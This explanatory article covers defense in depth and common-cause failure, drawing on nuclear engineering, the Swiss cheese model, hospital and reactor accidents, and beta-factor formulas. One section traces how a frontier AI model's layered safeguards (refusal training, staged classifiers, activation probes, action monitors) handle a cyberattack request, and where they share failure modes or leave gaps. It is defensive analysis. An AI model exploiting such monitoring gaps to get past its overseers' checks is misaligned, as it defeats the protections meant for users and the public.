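# Defense in depth and correlated failure across AI safeguards

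## What is defense in depth, and which layers protect AI systems?

Defense in depth means protecting against a harm with several layers, each meant to work if the others fail. Engineers apply the principle in nuclear power plants, chemical plants, aircraft, computer networks and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Developers of advanced AI systems now apply it too. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use other models to check users' requests and the system's answers, and suspend the accounts of users who keep making dangerous requests.

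People build several layers because they do not know how to build one perfect layer. A second layer helps only when the first fails. If whatever defeats the first layer also tends to defeat the second, the two protect little better than one. Engineers call this correlated failure. Nuclear engineers encountered the problem early and wrote detailed rules for dealing with it.

### Origins in war and nuclear power

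Thomas Wellock, the historian of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term "defense in depth" to the First World War. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, he describes how the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trench lines and strong points so that an enemy who overran the front line would still not break through.

Reactor builders took up the military language during the Second World War. At Hanford, in Washington State, the Manhattan Project ran reactors that made plutonium for atomic bombs. The people responsible for reactor safety feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up what they called "lines of defense": trained operators and emergency crews, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. If the backup shutdown system failed, they also had a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the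 operators' lives.

After the war, safety committees of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, sorted these measures into three groups: features that made a reactor inherently safe, physical barriers such as containment buildings, and active systems that shut the reactor down and cooled it. Experts disagreed on which mattered most, with some concentrating on the barriers and others giving weight to all three groups and to how people ran the reactor. The Commission's 1957 study of major accidents, WASH-740, already relied on defense in depth. According to the NRC (2016), the study held that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

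The term "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, in connection with plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current definition, quoted in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (Wallace, Fleming and Afzali, 2018), centers on "multiple independent and redundant layers", so that nobody relies exclusively on any one layer, however strong.

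### Four barriers and five levels

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), worked the principle out in detail in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The panel begins with what physically stands between radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor it counts four barriers:

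- the fuel matrix, the solid material in which the radioactive products form;
- the cladding, the sealed metal tube around the fuel;
- the boundary of the coolant system, meaning the vessel and pipes through which the cooling water flows;
- the containment, the strong, nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor.

The panel argues that barriers alone are not enough because they also need protection. If a coolant pipe breaks, for example, one barrier is lost, and the fuel may then overheat and damage the cladding, which is another barrier. The panel therefore adds five levels of defense, each a set of equipment and procedures that is used when the previous level fails.

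| Level | Purpose | Main means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Safety margins, proven materials, preventive maintenance |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems; surveillance | Automatic limits on reactor power and coolant pressure |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Safety systems that respond to a broken coolant pipe |
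| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures; accident management | Filtered venting of the containment |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response | Sheltering, evacuation, control of foodstuffs |

Early versions of the scheme had only three levels, which correspond roughly to the first three in the table. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led engineers to plan how to handle the loss of whole redundant systems, manage a melting core and protect people outside the plant.

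The panel puts prevention first. A plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, so keeping it in that state is more effective and predictable than dealing with the consequences. Operators therefore may not use accident management, at level 4, to excuse poor design at the earlier levels, or justify running a plant with one element of its defense missing by pointing to the elements that remain.

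The panel calls the independence of the levels a "key element" because a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, must not spread to the levels behind. Fires, floods and earthquakes are especially dangerous because they can cause an accident and at the same time disable the equipment meant to control it. Designers therefore divide the plant into fire zones and keep redundant safety lines physically apart.

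Independent levels make a plant safer and also make its safety easier to demonstrate. If a plant has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and moderately reliable components fail often enough for engineers to estimate a failure rate from experience. If the levels are few or depend on one another, each has to be extremely reliable, and there are too few past failures for a firm estimate. The panel adds that some things are hard to calculate in any case, including common-cause effects and the reliability of software.

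Independent layers are not always possible. If the steel vessel that holds the reactor core ruptures suddenly, no later layer can be counted on to compensate. For such cases the panel recommends extra precautions within the single layer, such as better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

### Independence and the arithmetic of layers

A layer, or safeguard, is a measure that can prevent, stop or limit a harm by itself. The layers that protect an AI system form its safeguard stack. Redundancy and diversity are two different ways to strengthen a stack. Redundancy means having more layers or components than the job needs when all of them work, such as two pumps where one would do. Diversity means building them differently so that they fail on different occasions, such as one pump that runs on electricity and another on steam.

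A second identical pump protects against a random breakdown of the first, but not against a design fault, since both pumps have it. Such a fault can cause common-mode failure, in which several layers fail in the same way, usually from a common cause. The IAEA's panel gives physical separation as the remedy for hazards such as fire, and diversity as the remedy for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance.

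Layers fail independently if the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. For two layers A and B, the probability that both fail is always

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The probability that safeguards A and B both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities only if the failures are independent. When failures are correlated, the probability is higher because B is more likely than usual to fail once A has failed.

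Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show both the appeal of layering and its weakness by comparing a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If harm requires all ten to fail and their failures are independent, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the probability is one in ten, which is ten times higher than with the single technique.

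Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes, and moderate correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit. If the first of the ten layers fails one time in ten, and each further layer fails half the time after the first has failed, all ten fail together about once in 5,000 cases. That is still far better than one in ten, but about two million times worse than the independent figure. The failure rates of the individual layers, which are easiest to measure, would be the same in both cases. Nuclear engineers have formulas for estimating the effect of shared causes.

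### One request, followed through a current system

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to decide what protection a capability requires. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes the layers of protection in some detail.

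Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks Astra to search widely used software for unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. Astra can act as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on its own, so the request may produce actions as well as text.

**Account checks.** Some protections apply before the user types anything. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity help for people and organizations it has vetted as defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. If it has already assessed an account as higher risk, it applies a stricter setting that makes the model refuse a broader range of requests.

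**Refusal training.** OpenAI trains Astra itself to decline requests that its policies forbid. This includes adversarial training, in which the model practices on jailbreaks, inputs written by people or other models to make it do what its safeguards should prevent. If the training works in this case, Astra declines and the attempt ends there.

**Classifiers on the conversation.** A safety classifier is a model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. OpenAI runs two tiers of classifiers on all conversations. The first is fast and checks only whether the content involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes flagged content to a second, slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model places Astra's response within a written classification of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

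**Probes of internal activity.** While Astra produces an answer, further classifiers read its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI applies this safeguard to higher-risk uses. Activation patterns differ between models, so the company must train new classifiers for each one.

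**Monitoring of actions.** If Astra does start work, a different system reviews its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before and between actions). This guards against a second danger, that the model does something its user never asked for, such as transferring private data or destroying files. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but it runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can occur before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also varies by product. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the conversation automatically.

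**Human approval.** When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. In other settings, the task simply stops, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. This step protects an honest user from a misbehaving model. It doesn't help in the example, where the user approving the action wants the attack to happen.

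**Limits on tools and networks.** OpenAI restricts outgoing network traffic and isolates its higher-risk research work from other systems. These controls mainly protect the company's infrastructure, its customers' data and the model weights (the model's learned numbers). They also limit what a misbehaving agent could reach during development. OpenAI says the security controls on its research environment together provide "defense in depth". Inside the company, monitoring of Astra's tool use can also page staff, who can stop a run.

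**Later review.** Some misuse becomes visible only over time, because a user can spread a harmful project over many sessions or accounts, with each request looking acceptable on its own. OpenAI therefore reviews accounts whose activity passes set thresholds, first with automated tools and in certain cases by hand, and can restrict or ban them. OpenAI gives a further reason for this layer in biology. It hypothesizes that a person trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, so persistent probing is a greater concern than one bad answer that slips past a layer. This reasoning applies less easily to cyberattacks, where a single working exploit can do damage.

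Anthropic, another leading developer, has built something similar for Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared in July. According to NeuralTrust, a vendor of AI security products, the model's cybersecurity safeguards have two stages. A probe screens internal activations across all traffic, and a trained language-model classifier then examines the conversations the probe flags. Vetted security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted, much as they can at OpenAI.

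Anthropic also varies the strength of its safeguards by model. Claude Sonnet 5 has cybersecurity protections similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than Mythos 5. The IAEA's panel reasoned similarly that the amount and type of radioactive material in a reactor influence how many lines of defense the plant needs and how strong they must be.

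### How many layers is that?

The list above overstates the number of layers, because some of its entries are stages of a single layer. OpenAI's safety reasoner examines only what a first-tier classifier has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous conversation that the classifier misses. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic's probe and classifier work the same way.

When a second classifier reviews only the requests that the first one flags, a dangerous request gets through if either classifier misses it. Suppose each misses one dangerous request in ten, and the misses are independent. Together they would miss 19 in a hundred, whereas two layers that each checked every request and could each block it would miss only one in a hundred. Developers still have good reasons to use two stages, because screening everything with a small model saves money and the larger model corrects its false alarms,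 so fewer legitimate users are blocked. OpenAI does add some redundancy within the first stage, where it runs more than one kind of classifier and lets any of them escalate a conversation.

Refusal training and the classifier system are fully separate layers because either can stop a harmful answer without the other. Later review is only partly separate. It can stop an account after the live safeguards have failed, but it usually starts from what OpenAI's monitoring systems have recorded, so misuse that the monitors do not recognize may not trigger a review.

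Most of these layers are AI models, including Astra, the classifiers that screen topics, the classifiers that read activations, the safety reasoner and the monitor that follows the agent's actions. The account checks, network limits and human decisions are not AI models, although people who review accounts often see a case because a model flagged it. The activation classifiers also depend directly on the model they guard, since its internal activity is their only input.

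OpenAI recognizes this independence problem. For biology, it trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training serves the same purpose as separate fire zones in a reactor. It removes one way that a single mistake, such as a gap in one set of training examples, could weaken two layers at once. But it does not establish that the layers fail independently, because they may have other things in common.

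### Developers' commitments to layering

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a safety approach that layers model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI considers it likely that any model based on deep learning will have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, so it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. For misaligned behavior, OpenAI puts prevention first, much as the IAEA's panel does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names the model's own alignment (its tendency to act as its developers and users intend) as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional one. The company says monitoring cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase, and it hopes future models will never trigger the monitoring.

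Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind, in a 2025 paper on its approach to technical AI safety, sets out a range of techniques and explicitly appeals to defense in depth when discussing misuse. They also cite an OpenAI post that lists the principle among the core ideas behind the company's safety work. Anthropic applies the principle too, using probes, classifiers and vetted access together as safeguards around its models.

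The practice has spread beyond these three companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. They had tested the models before release and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these initiatives remain voluntary.

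According to Dung and Mai, people working on AI alignment often used to look for one solution that would make a system safe, an approach the two call the "unitary model". Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is dependable enough to rely on alone when the possible harm is catastrophic, and that combining fallible techniques is the better strategy. They borrow an image from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

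## Does the Swiss cheese model explain how accidents happen?

Dung and Mai borrow the image of Swiss cheese from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. In his model, the slices are defenses against a hazard and the holes are weaknesses in them.

The model describes many accidents well, and it has led investigators to look for causes beyond the last person's mistake. But it doesn't explain why holes in different slices line up, which anyone who relies on several safeguards needs to know.

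### How Reason arrived at the picture

Reason began studying human error in the early 1970s after a slip of his own. A noisy cat distracted him while he was making tea, and he spooned cat food into the teapot, as Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model and its critics. By the late 1980s, investigators of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were reporting causes far from the people at the controls. Reason therefore distinguished two kinds of contribution to an accident.

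Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot misreading a dial or a nurse skipping a check. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions about design, staffing, training or maintenance leave behind, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in a body without causing disease until other factors combine with them. He first called them latent errors, but John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, persuaded him to change the term because a decision can create such a weakness without being a mistake.

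Wreathall also supplied the layers, drawing overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. The Swiss cheese model therefore derives directly from defense in depth in nuclear power. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, proposed the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s.

Reason redrew the model several times, and the meaning of the slices changed along the way.

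| Version | What the slices stand for | What the drawing shows about causes |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Error* (1990) | Parts of an organization: senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions, the work itself and, last, the defenses | Weaknesses at the top pass through the other parts to the defenses |
| *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) | Defenses only | A triangle below the slices contains unsafe acts, workplace factors and organizational factors, which produce the holes |
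| Article in the *British Medical Journal* (2000) | Defenses only | Nothing beyond slices, holes and an arrow |

The 1997 book also contains a simpler drawing that labels some holes as active failures and others as latent conditions. The 2000 drawing dropped the labels, although the article still explained the distinction. Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason simplified the drawing because doctors knew less about human error research than people in aviation or nuclear power. The 2000 drawing became the famous one, and nearly all the criticism concerns it.

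### A fatal injection

In January 2001 staff at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, England, injected the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the spine of a young man with leukemia, and he died. Vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein, and injecting it into the spine is almost always fatal.

An investigator who stopped at the injection would find one active failure, by the people holding the syringe. An investigator using Reason's model would also examine why the safeguards failed. Vincristine can enter a patient's spine only if it reaches the place where staff are giving a spinal injection and everyone there fails to notice that it is the wrong drug. The slices are the measures meant to prevent each of these, and each hole has its own causes. The official report, *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (Toft, 2001), attributed the death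 to a "socio-technical systems failure" and made 48 recommendations. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, they included changes to practices and protocols in both the pharmacy and the wards.

The history of the error supports this reading. *Not again*, a commentary on the case, notes that the hospital suspended two doctors and that newspapers counted up to 13 identical cases in the previous 15 years. Noble and Donaldson's *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* calls it a "classic systems error" that had gone unsolved for nearly 40 years. When different people keep making the same fatal mistake, suspending two doctors is unlikely to prevent the next one. But the Swiss cheese model doesn't help decide which of the 48 changes matters most, or estimate how likely the same failures are to coincide again.

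Some accidents involve no frontline error. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), a defense of the model, cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Both accidents resulted from management decisions made before launch, and no unsafe act by either crew contributed. Reason had already allowed for such accidents in a 1993 drawing, which added a path directly from management decisions to weakened defenses.

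### Why do the holes line up?

Reason's readers have explained accidents in two different ways. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, with harm occurring when they all happen to align, which makes an accident largely bad luck. In Hopkins's view, major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, for reasons that lie in the organization and may be few.

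The two answers lead to different remedies. Suppose a hospital ward checks every injection twice. On a normal day, each check misses one error in 100. On one day in 50, the ward is badly understaffed and each check misses half of all errors. Within any single day, the two checks fail independently.

Averaged over all days, each check misses about 2 percent of errors, so if the checks failed independently, both would miss about 4 errors in 10,000. In fact both miss about 51 in 10,000, nearly all of them on the understaffed days. A third check by the same staff would only halve that figure, while ending the understaffing would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Understaffing is a latent condition in Reason's sense, and it lines up the holes by weakening both checks on the same days.

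The 1997 drawing can show one organizational factor in the triangle weakening several defenses, but the 2000 drawing cannot. Critics including Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann have also objected that the model doesn't explain how to identify the slices or holes in a real workplace. Shappell and Wiegmann developed a detailed classification of human errors for use in aviation.

Reason accepted part of the criticism in a 2006 review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, written with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries. He conceded that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", meaning that no experiment could show it to be false, but he had never meant it as a testable theory. Larouzee and Le Coze consider this a fair defense, since the model's value lies in giving people with different training a shared picture. That justifies using the model as a teaching aid,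 but a picture that fits every accident cannot show which system will have the next one.

Reason's claims about latent conditions are easier to test. In 1988 he proposed that systems with more latent conditions are more likely to have accidents, and that investigators can find these conditions beforehand, whereas active errors are hard to predict. In the same period Shell funded Tripod, a project that used general types of failure as warning indicators. Finding latent conditions only after an accident is much weaker evidence because, as Reason noted, almost any investigation that digs deeply enough will find some.

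### The comparison with falling dominoes

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, calls the Swiss cheese model a new version of the domino theory that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes, after a person's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, and the accident. Hollnagel puts Reason's model in a more advanced class than Heinrich's, but still calls it linear because causes in it act in only one direction. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise groups the two as chain-of-event models and warns that an investigator's choice of model shapes the findings.

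Hopkins answers Leveson by distinguishing two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause brings about its effect by itself, as the first domino brings down the row. A necessary cause is something without which the accident would not have happened. Holes are necessary causes, but a hole in the first barrier is not sufficient, because the second barrier will normally hold and stop the accident.

Hopkins is right that Reason's model is not a domino theory. But his argument relies on the second barrier usually holding after the first has failed, which is true only if the barriers are reasonably independent. In a footnote he acknowledges that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the fault of the model. Dominoes are still a better picture of such systems, and the Swiss cheese diagram doesn't help an investigator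 tell which kind of system they are dealing with.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as systemic because it covers the whole organization, including its senior managers. They also point to a 1995 version that had feedback in both directions, but Reason soon abandoned it, and few people who use the cheese picture will have seen it.

### Who gets the blame?

Critics disagree about whom the model leads investigators to blame. Leveson thinks it puts too much weight on human error. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, associates it with an older way of thinking in which the people operating a system must be at fault whenever no machine has broken. In 2004, by contrast, a group of transport safety specialists warned that investigations based on the model can turn into a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary mistake.

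The second complaint is stronger, and Reason made it himself. In his 1997 book, he wondered whether investigators had gone too far in looking for causes distant from the accident in time and place. In *Beyond the organisational accident* (Reason, 2004), he argued that health care also needs "error wisdom" among frontline staff, who can sometimes stop a developing accident at the last moment. Leveson's criticism is harder to defend, because the model traces unsafe acts back to the conditions that produced them.

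Dekker also objects that looking back from an accident makes its causes seem more obvious than they were. Hopkins agrees that this bias is a serious problem when assigning blame, but sees hindsight as an advantage when trying to prevent accidents. That is reasonable, but people may use the same report for both purposes.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A deeper objection is that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even when each part does what its designers intended. Leveson and Hollnagel both build their approaches around interactions. Dekker warns that someone who thinks in terms of separate parts will work on the quality of each one and fail to examine the system as a whole.

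For example, a hospital pharmacy might send all of a patient's drugs to the ward together so that none goes missing, and the ward's staff might give whatever has arrived that day so that no treatment is late. Both rules are sensible and everyone follows them, but together they can put an intravenous drug beside a spinal needle.

A defender of the model can reply that this hospital lacked a rule to keep the two drugs apart, and that a missing barrier is a hole. That description fits after the accident, but an inspector who examined each existing slice beforehand would have found them all sound. Reason continued to regard his model as systemic, and wrote in 2008 that practical usefulness matters more in accident research than a single correct account. By that standard, the model is better for organizing what investigators already know about an accident than for discovering harmful interactions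 in advance.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some critics had reputations to make or competing methods to sell. But Reason was a consultant too, and he and Wreathall ran a company that did safety work for large firms, so motives are a poor guide to which side is right.

### What do people see in the picture?

Perneger tested whether professionals share an understanding of the model. He handed out questionnaires at a health care quality conference and posted the same questions online. Of the 159 people who gave usable answers, 85 said they knew the model well, and he analyzed only those 85. They saw the drawing from 2000 without its labels and ticked every statement that fitted their understanding of it. Perneger had decided beforehand which statements were compatible with the model.

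The 85 respondents averaged 15.3 correct answers out of 23, or about two-thirds. That overstates how much they agreed with him, because leaving a wrong statement unticked also counted as correct, and someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, respondents ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that were compatible with the model.

The answers to particular questions are more revealing:

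- 72 percent recognized a slice as a barrier that protects patients.
- 48 percent recognized the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's injury.
- 31 percent knew that an active error appears as one of the holes.
- 89 percent would make the system safer by plugging a hole, but only 32 percent by adding a slice.

So most of these professionals, looking at the best-known illustration of defense in depth, did not choose its basic step of adding another layer. The sample was small and self-selected, and Perneger had not validated the questionnaire. But people with a special interest in patient safety were probably overrepresented, which makes the low scores more striking. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a loose picture can help people from different professions work together because each can interpret it in their own way. That may be true when people discuss safety, but a loose picture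 is a poor basis for claiming that a system is safe, because people who say it has "several layers" need to mean the same thing.

### What the picture hides about AI safeguards

The picture makes it hard to see that holes in different AI safeguards can have the same cause. A developer's refusal training and its safety classifiers, for example, may both rely on the same written account of which requests are dangerous. A threat missing from that account would leave a hole in both, just as understaffing weakened both checks on the imaginary ward. The picture also suggests that holes line up by chance, whereas a person attacking an AI system searches for holes that line up.

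The slices in the picture also don't affect one another, while a layer in a safeguard stack changes what the next layer receives. In a two-stage system like OpenAI's, for example, the first classifier determines what reaches the second.

Layers that work separately can also affect one another. A model trained to refuse stops the dangerous requests it recognizes, so the harmful answers left for a classifier to catch are mostly replies to requests the model failed to recognize. These answers may be harder for the classifier to catch too. A developer who tests the classifier on a general collection of dangerous requests learns its overall failure rate, but the strength of the stack depends on its failure rate on the requests that get past the model.

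## How much protection do redundant layers lose when they share a cause of failure?

On the imaginary ward, understaffing weakened both checks on the same days. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event or condition makes several layers fail. Nuclear engineers have developed ways to calculate its effect, and two accidents show why they needed these methods.

### A cable fire and a flood

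Units 1 and 2 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shared a control room. Cables ran from its switches and gauges into a room directly below, and from there to equipment throughout the plant. On March 22, 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with an open flame set fire to the flammable seal around some cables where they passed through a wall. According to the NRC, the fire spread only a few feet in the room where it started. It also burned on the other side of the wall, where nobody noticed it until it had badly damaged the cables that controlled the two reactors.

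The fire reached both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment, Division I and Division II. Nuclear Engineering International reports that operators saw circuits in both divisions failing while lights on the control panels gave false indications. The fire burned for over six hours and destroyed thousands of cables (Lochbaum, 2015, *Fire at the Nuclear Plant*). It disabled every emergency core cooling system on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2.

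The water in Unit 1, normally about 16 feet above the fuel, began to fall. Operators lowered the reactor pressure so that a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency cooling equipment, could push water in. What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* estimates that about an hour remained before the water would have uncovered the core. Operators restored normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

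Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, concludes that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers". The NRC's review group on the Browns Ferry fire acknowledged how hard this is to foresee. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), it wrote that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident when regulators licensed the plant.

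The Fukushima plant in Japan lost its layers differently. Its cooling systems needed electricity, which could come from the outside grid, emergency supplies on the site, or batteries. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency supplies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, the plant was designed to rely on batteries for up to eight hours while workers restored another source of power. That took nine days, during which three reactor cores overheated and were damaged.

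Multiplying the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the emergency supplies would have treated the two losses as independent, but one earthquake led to both. The resulting flood also disabled the batteries, the last source of power, at two of the three damaged reactors. The IAEA's panel had warned of this danger in 1996.

### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, a nuclear engineer, published the simplest model of common-cause failure in 1975. It needs only two numbers, Q and β. Q, the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a component fails when it is needed. β, the beta factor, is the share of those failures in which its redundant partners also fail from the same cause.

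These two numbers divide a component's failures into two parts:

- independent failures, with probability (1 − β)Q;
- common-cause failures, with probability βQ.

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and needs only one. It loses its water supply if both pumps happen to fail independently, which has probability ((1 − β)Q)², or if a shared cause disables both, which has probability βQ. Adding the two gives

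P(both pumps fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

The sum slightly overcounts, because both things could happen on the same occasion, but the error is negligible when failures are rare.

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 0.1, so one failure in ten also disables the other pump. The probability that both pumps fail independently is 0.0009², or about 0.0000008. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, about a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate expected if all failures were independent. Shared causes account for more than 99 percent of the pair's failures.

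A third identical pump barely helps. It reduces the probability that all the pumps fail independently to (0.0009)³, less than one in a billion, but a shared cause still disables all three with probability βQ. Adding more identical pumps can't bring the system's failure probability below βQ.

| Pumps installed (one is enough) | Independent failures | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
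| Two | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Three | 0.001 | 10 | 100 |

*System failures per million demands, if each pump fails 1,000 times per million.*

The second pump still makes the system about ten times more reliable when β is 0.1. In general, redundancy cannot improve reliability by more than a factor of 1/β. To improve it further, engineers must make each pump more reliable or reduce β, for example by separating the pumps or building them differently.

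In the formula, shared causes also matter more as components improve. The common-cause part is larger than the independent part when β is greater than roughly Q. That threshold is about 8 percent for pumps that fail once in ten demands, but only 0.1 percent for pumps that fail once in 1,000.

### When only some of the components fail

The beta-factor model assumes that a component fails either alone or together with its whole group. In a group of four valves, for example, it does not allow a shared cause to disable only two or three. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of equipment on oil and gas installations, that such partial failures do occur. The simplification makes no difference with two components but can distort the result with three or more.

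Engineers developed the multiple Greek letter model in the 1980s to deal with this. It keeps β as the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component. It adds γ (gamma), the probability that a shared failure reaches at least two others, and larger groups need further letters. For a group of three, the probabilities are:

- one particular component fails alone: (1 − β)Q;
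- one particular pair fails together: ½β(1 − γ)Q;
- all three fail together: βγQ.

The ½ is there because each component belongs to two pairs, which divide its two-way failures between them.

With Q = 0.001, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the multiple Greek letter model gives about 50 failures per million demands for a system that needs only one of three pumps. The beta-factor model gives 100, which is too pessimistic. If the system needs two of the three pumps, a shared failure of any pair defeats it. The multiple Greek letter model gives about 127 failures per million in that case, and the beta-factor model gives 102. The simpler model may therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, depending on how many components the system needs.

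The alpha-factor model describes the same events in a form that is easier to estimate from records. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the University of California, Los Angeles define each alpha factor as a fraction of failure events. For a group of m components,

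αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause.

Suppose the records for a group of two pumps show 95 events in which one pump failed and 5 in which both did. Then α₂, the share of events in which both pumps failed, is 5 percent. β is the share of pump failures that happened in shared events, which is 10 out of 105, or about 9.5 percent. Using α₂ in place of β would underestimate the risk by almost half.

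### Where do the numbers come from?

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. According to its *CCF Parameter Estimates*, staff search the event reports that plant operators file and two equipment databases. They use the most recent 15 years of data. They start with typical values for a broad class of equipment and adjust them to the events recorded for a particular type of component.

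The estimates depend heavily on how analysts group the data. Ma and colleagues found that when analysts treated each type of component separately, the starting values for pumps and generators fell by about 40 to 70 percent, while those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, became two to three times higher. The estimates also depend on the cause of failure. When an electric pump fails to start, the general estimate is that a second pump fails with it in about 1.1 percent of events, but this rises to 3.5 percent when the cause is the pump's surroundings, such as heat, fire or debris.

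Recent data are also sparse. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, about 3 a year. Just two of those 13 were complete failures of a redundant group. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make estimation increasingly difficult and suggest that analysts may need a new method.

The choice of statistical method also matters when there are so few events. Kelly and Hemphill used simulations to compare ways of estimating common-cause failure from sparse data gathered at different plants. The method that worked best for very rare failures assumes that shocks strike a system and that each component has some chance of failing in each shock. It could underestimate the true probability when failures did not follow that pattern. The calculation also depends on whether a plant tests its redundant components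 together or at staggered times, which Degonish (2026) examines in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*.

Other industries have less data than nuclear power. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations, looking for components of the same kind that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. They suggested β values of 11 to 20 percent for the seven equipment groups they studied, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the industry's 2013 handbook. For fire dampers, the value rose from 5 to 20 percent. Common-cause failures account for most failures of redundant systems, so raising β from 5 to 12 percent, as the study did for shutdown valves, more than doubles the calculated failure rate of a pair of valves.

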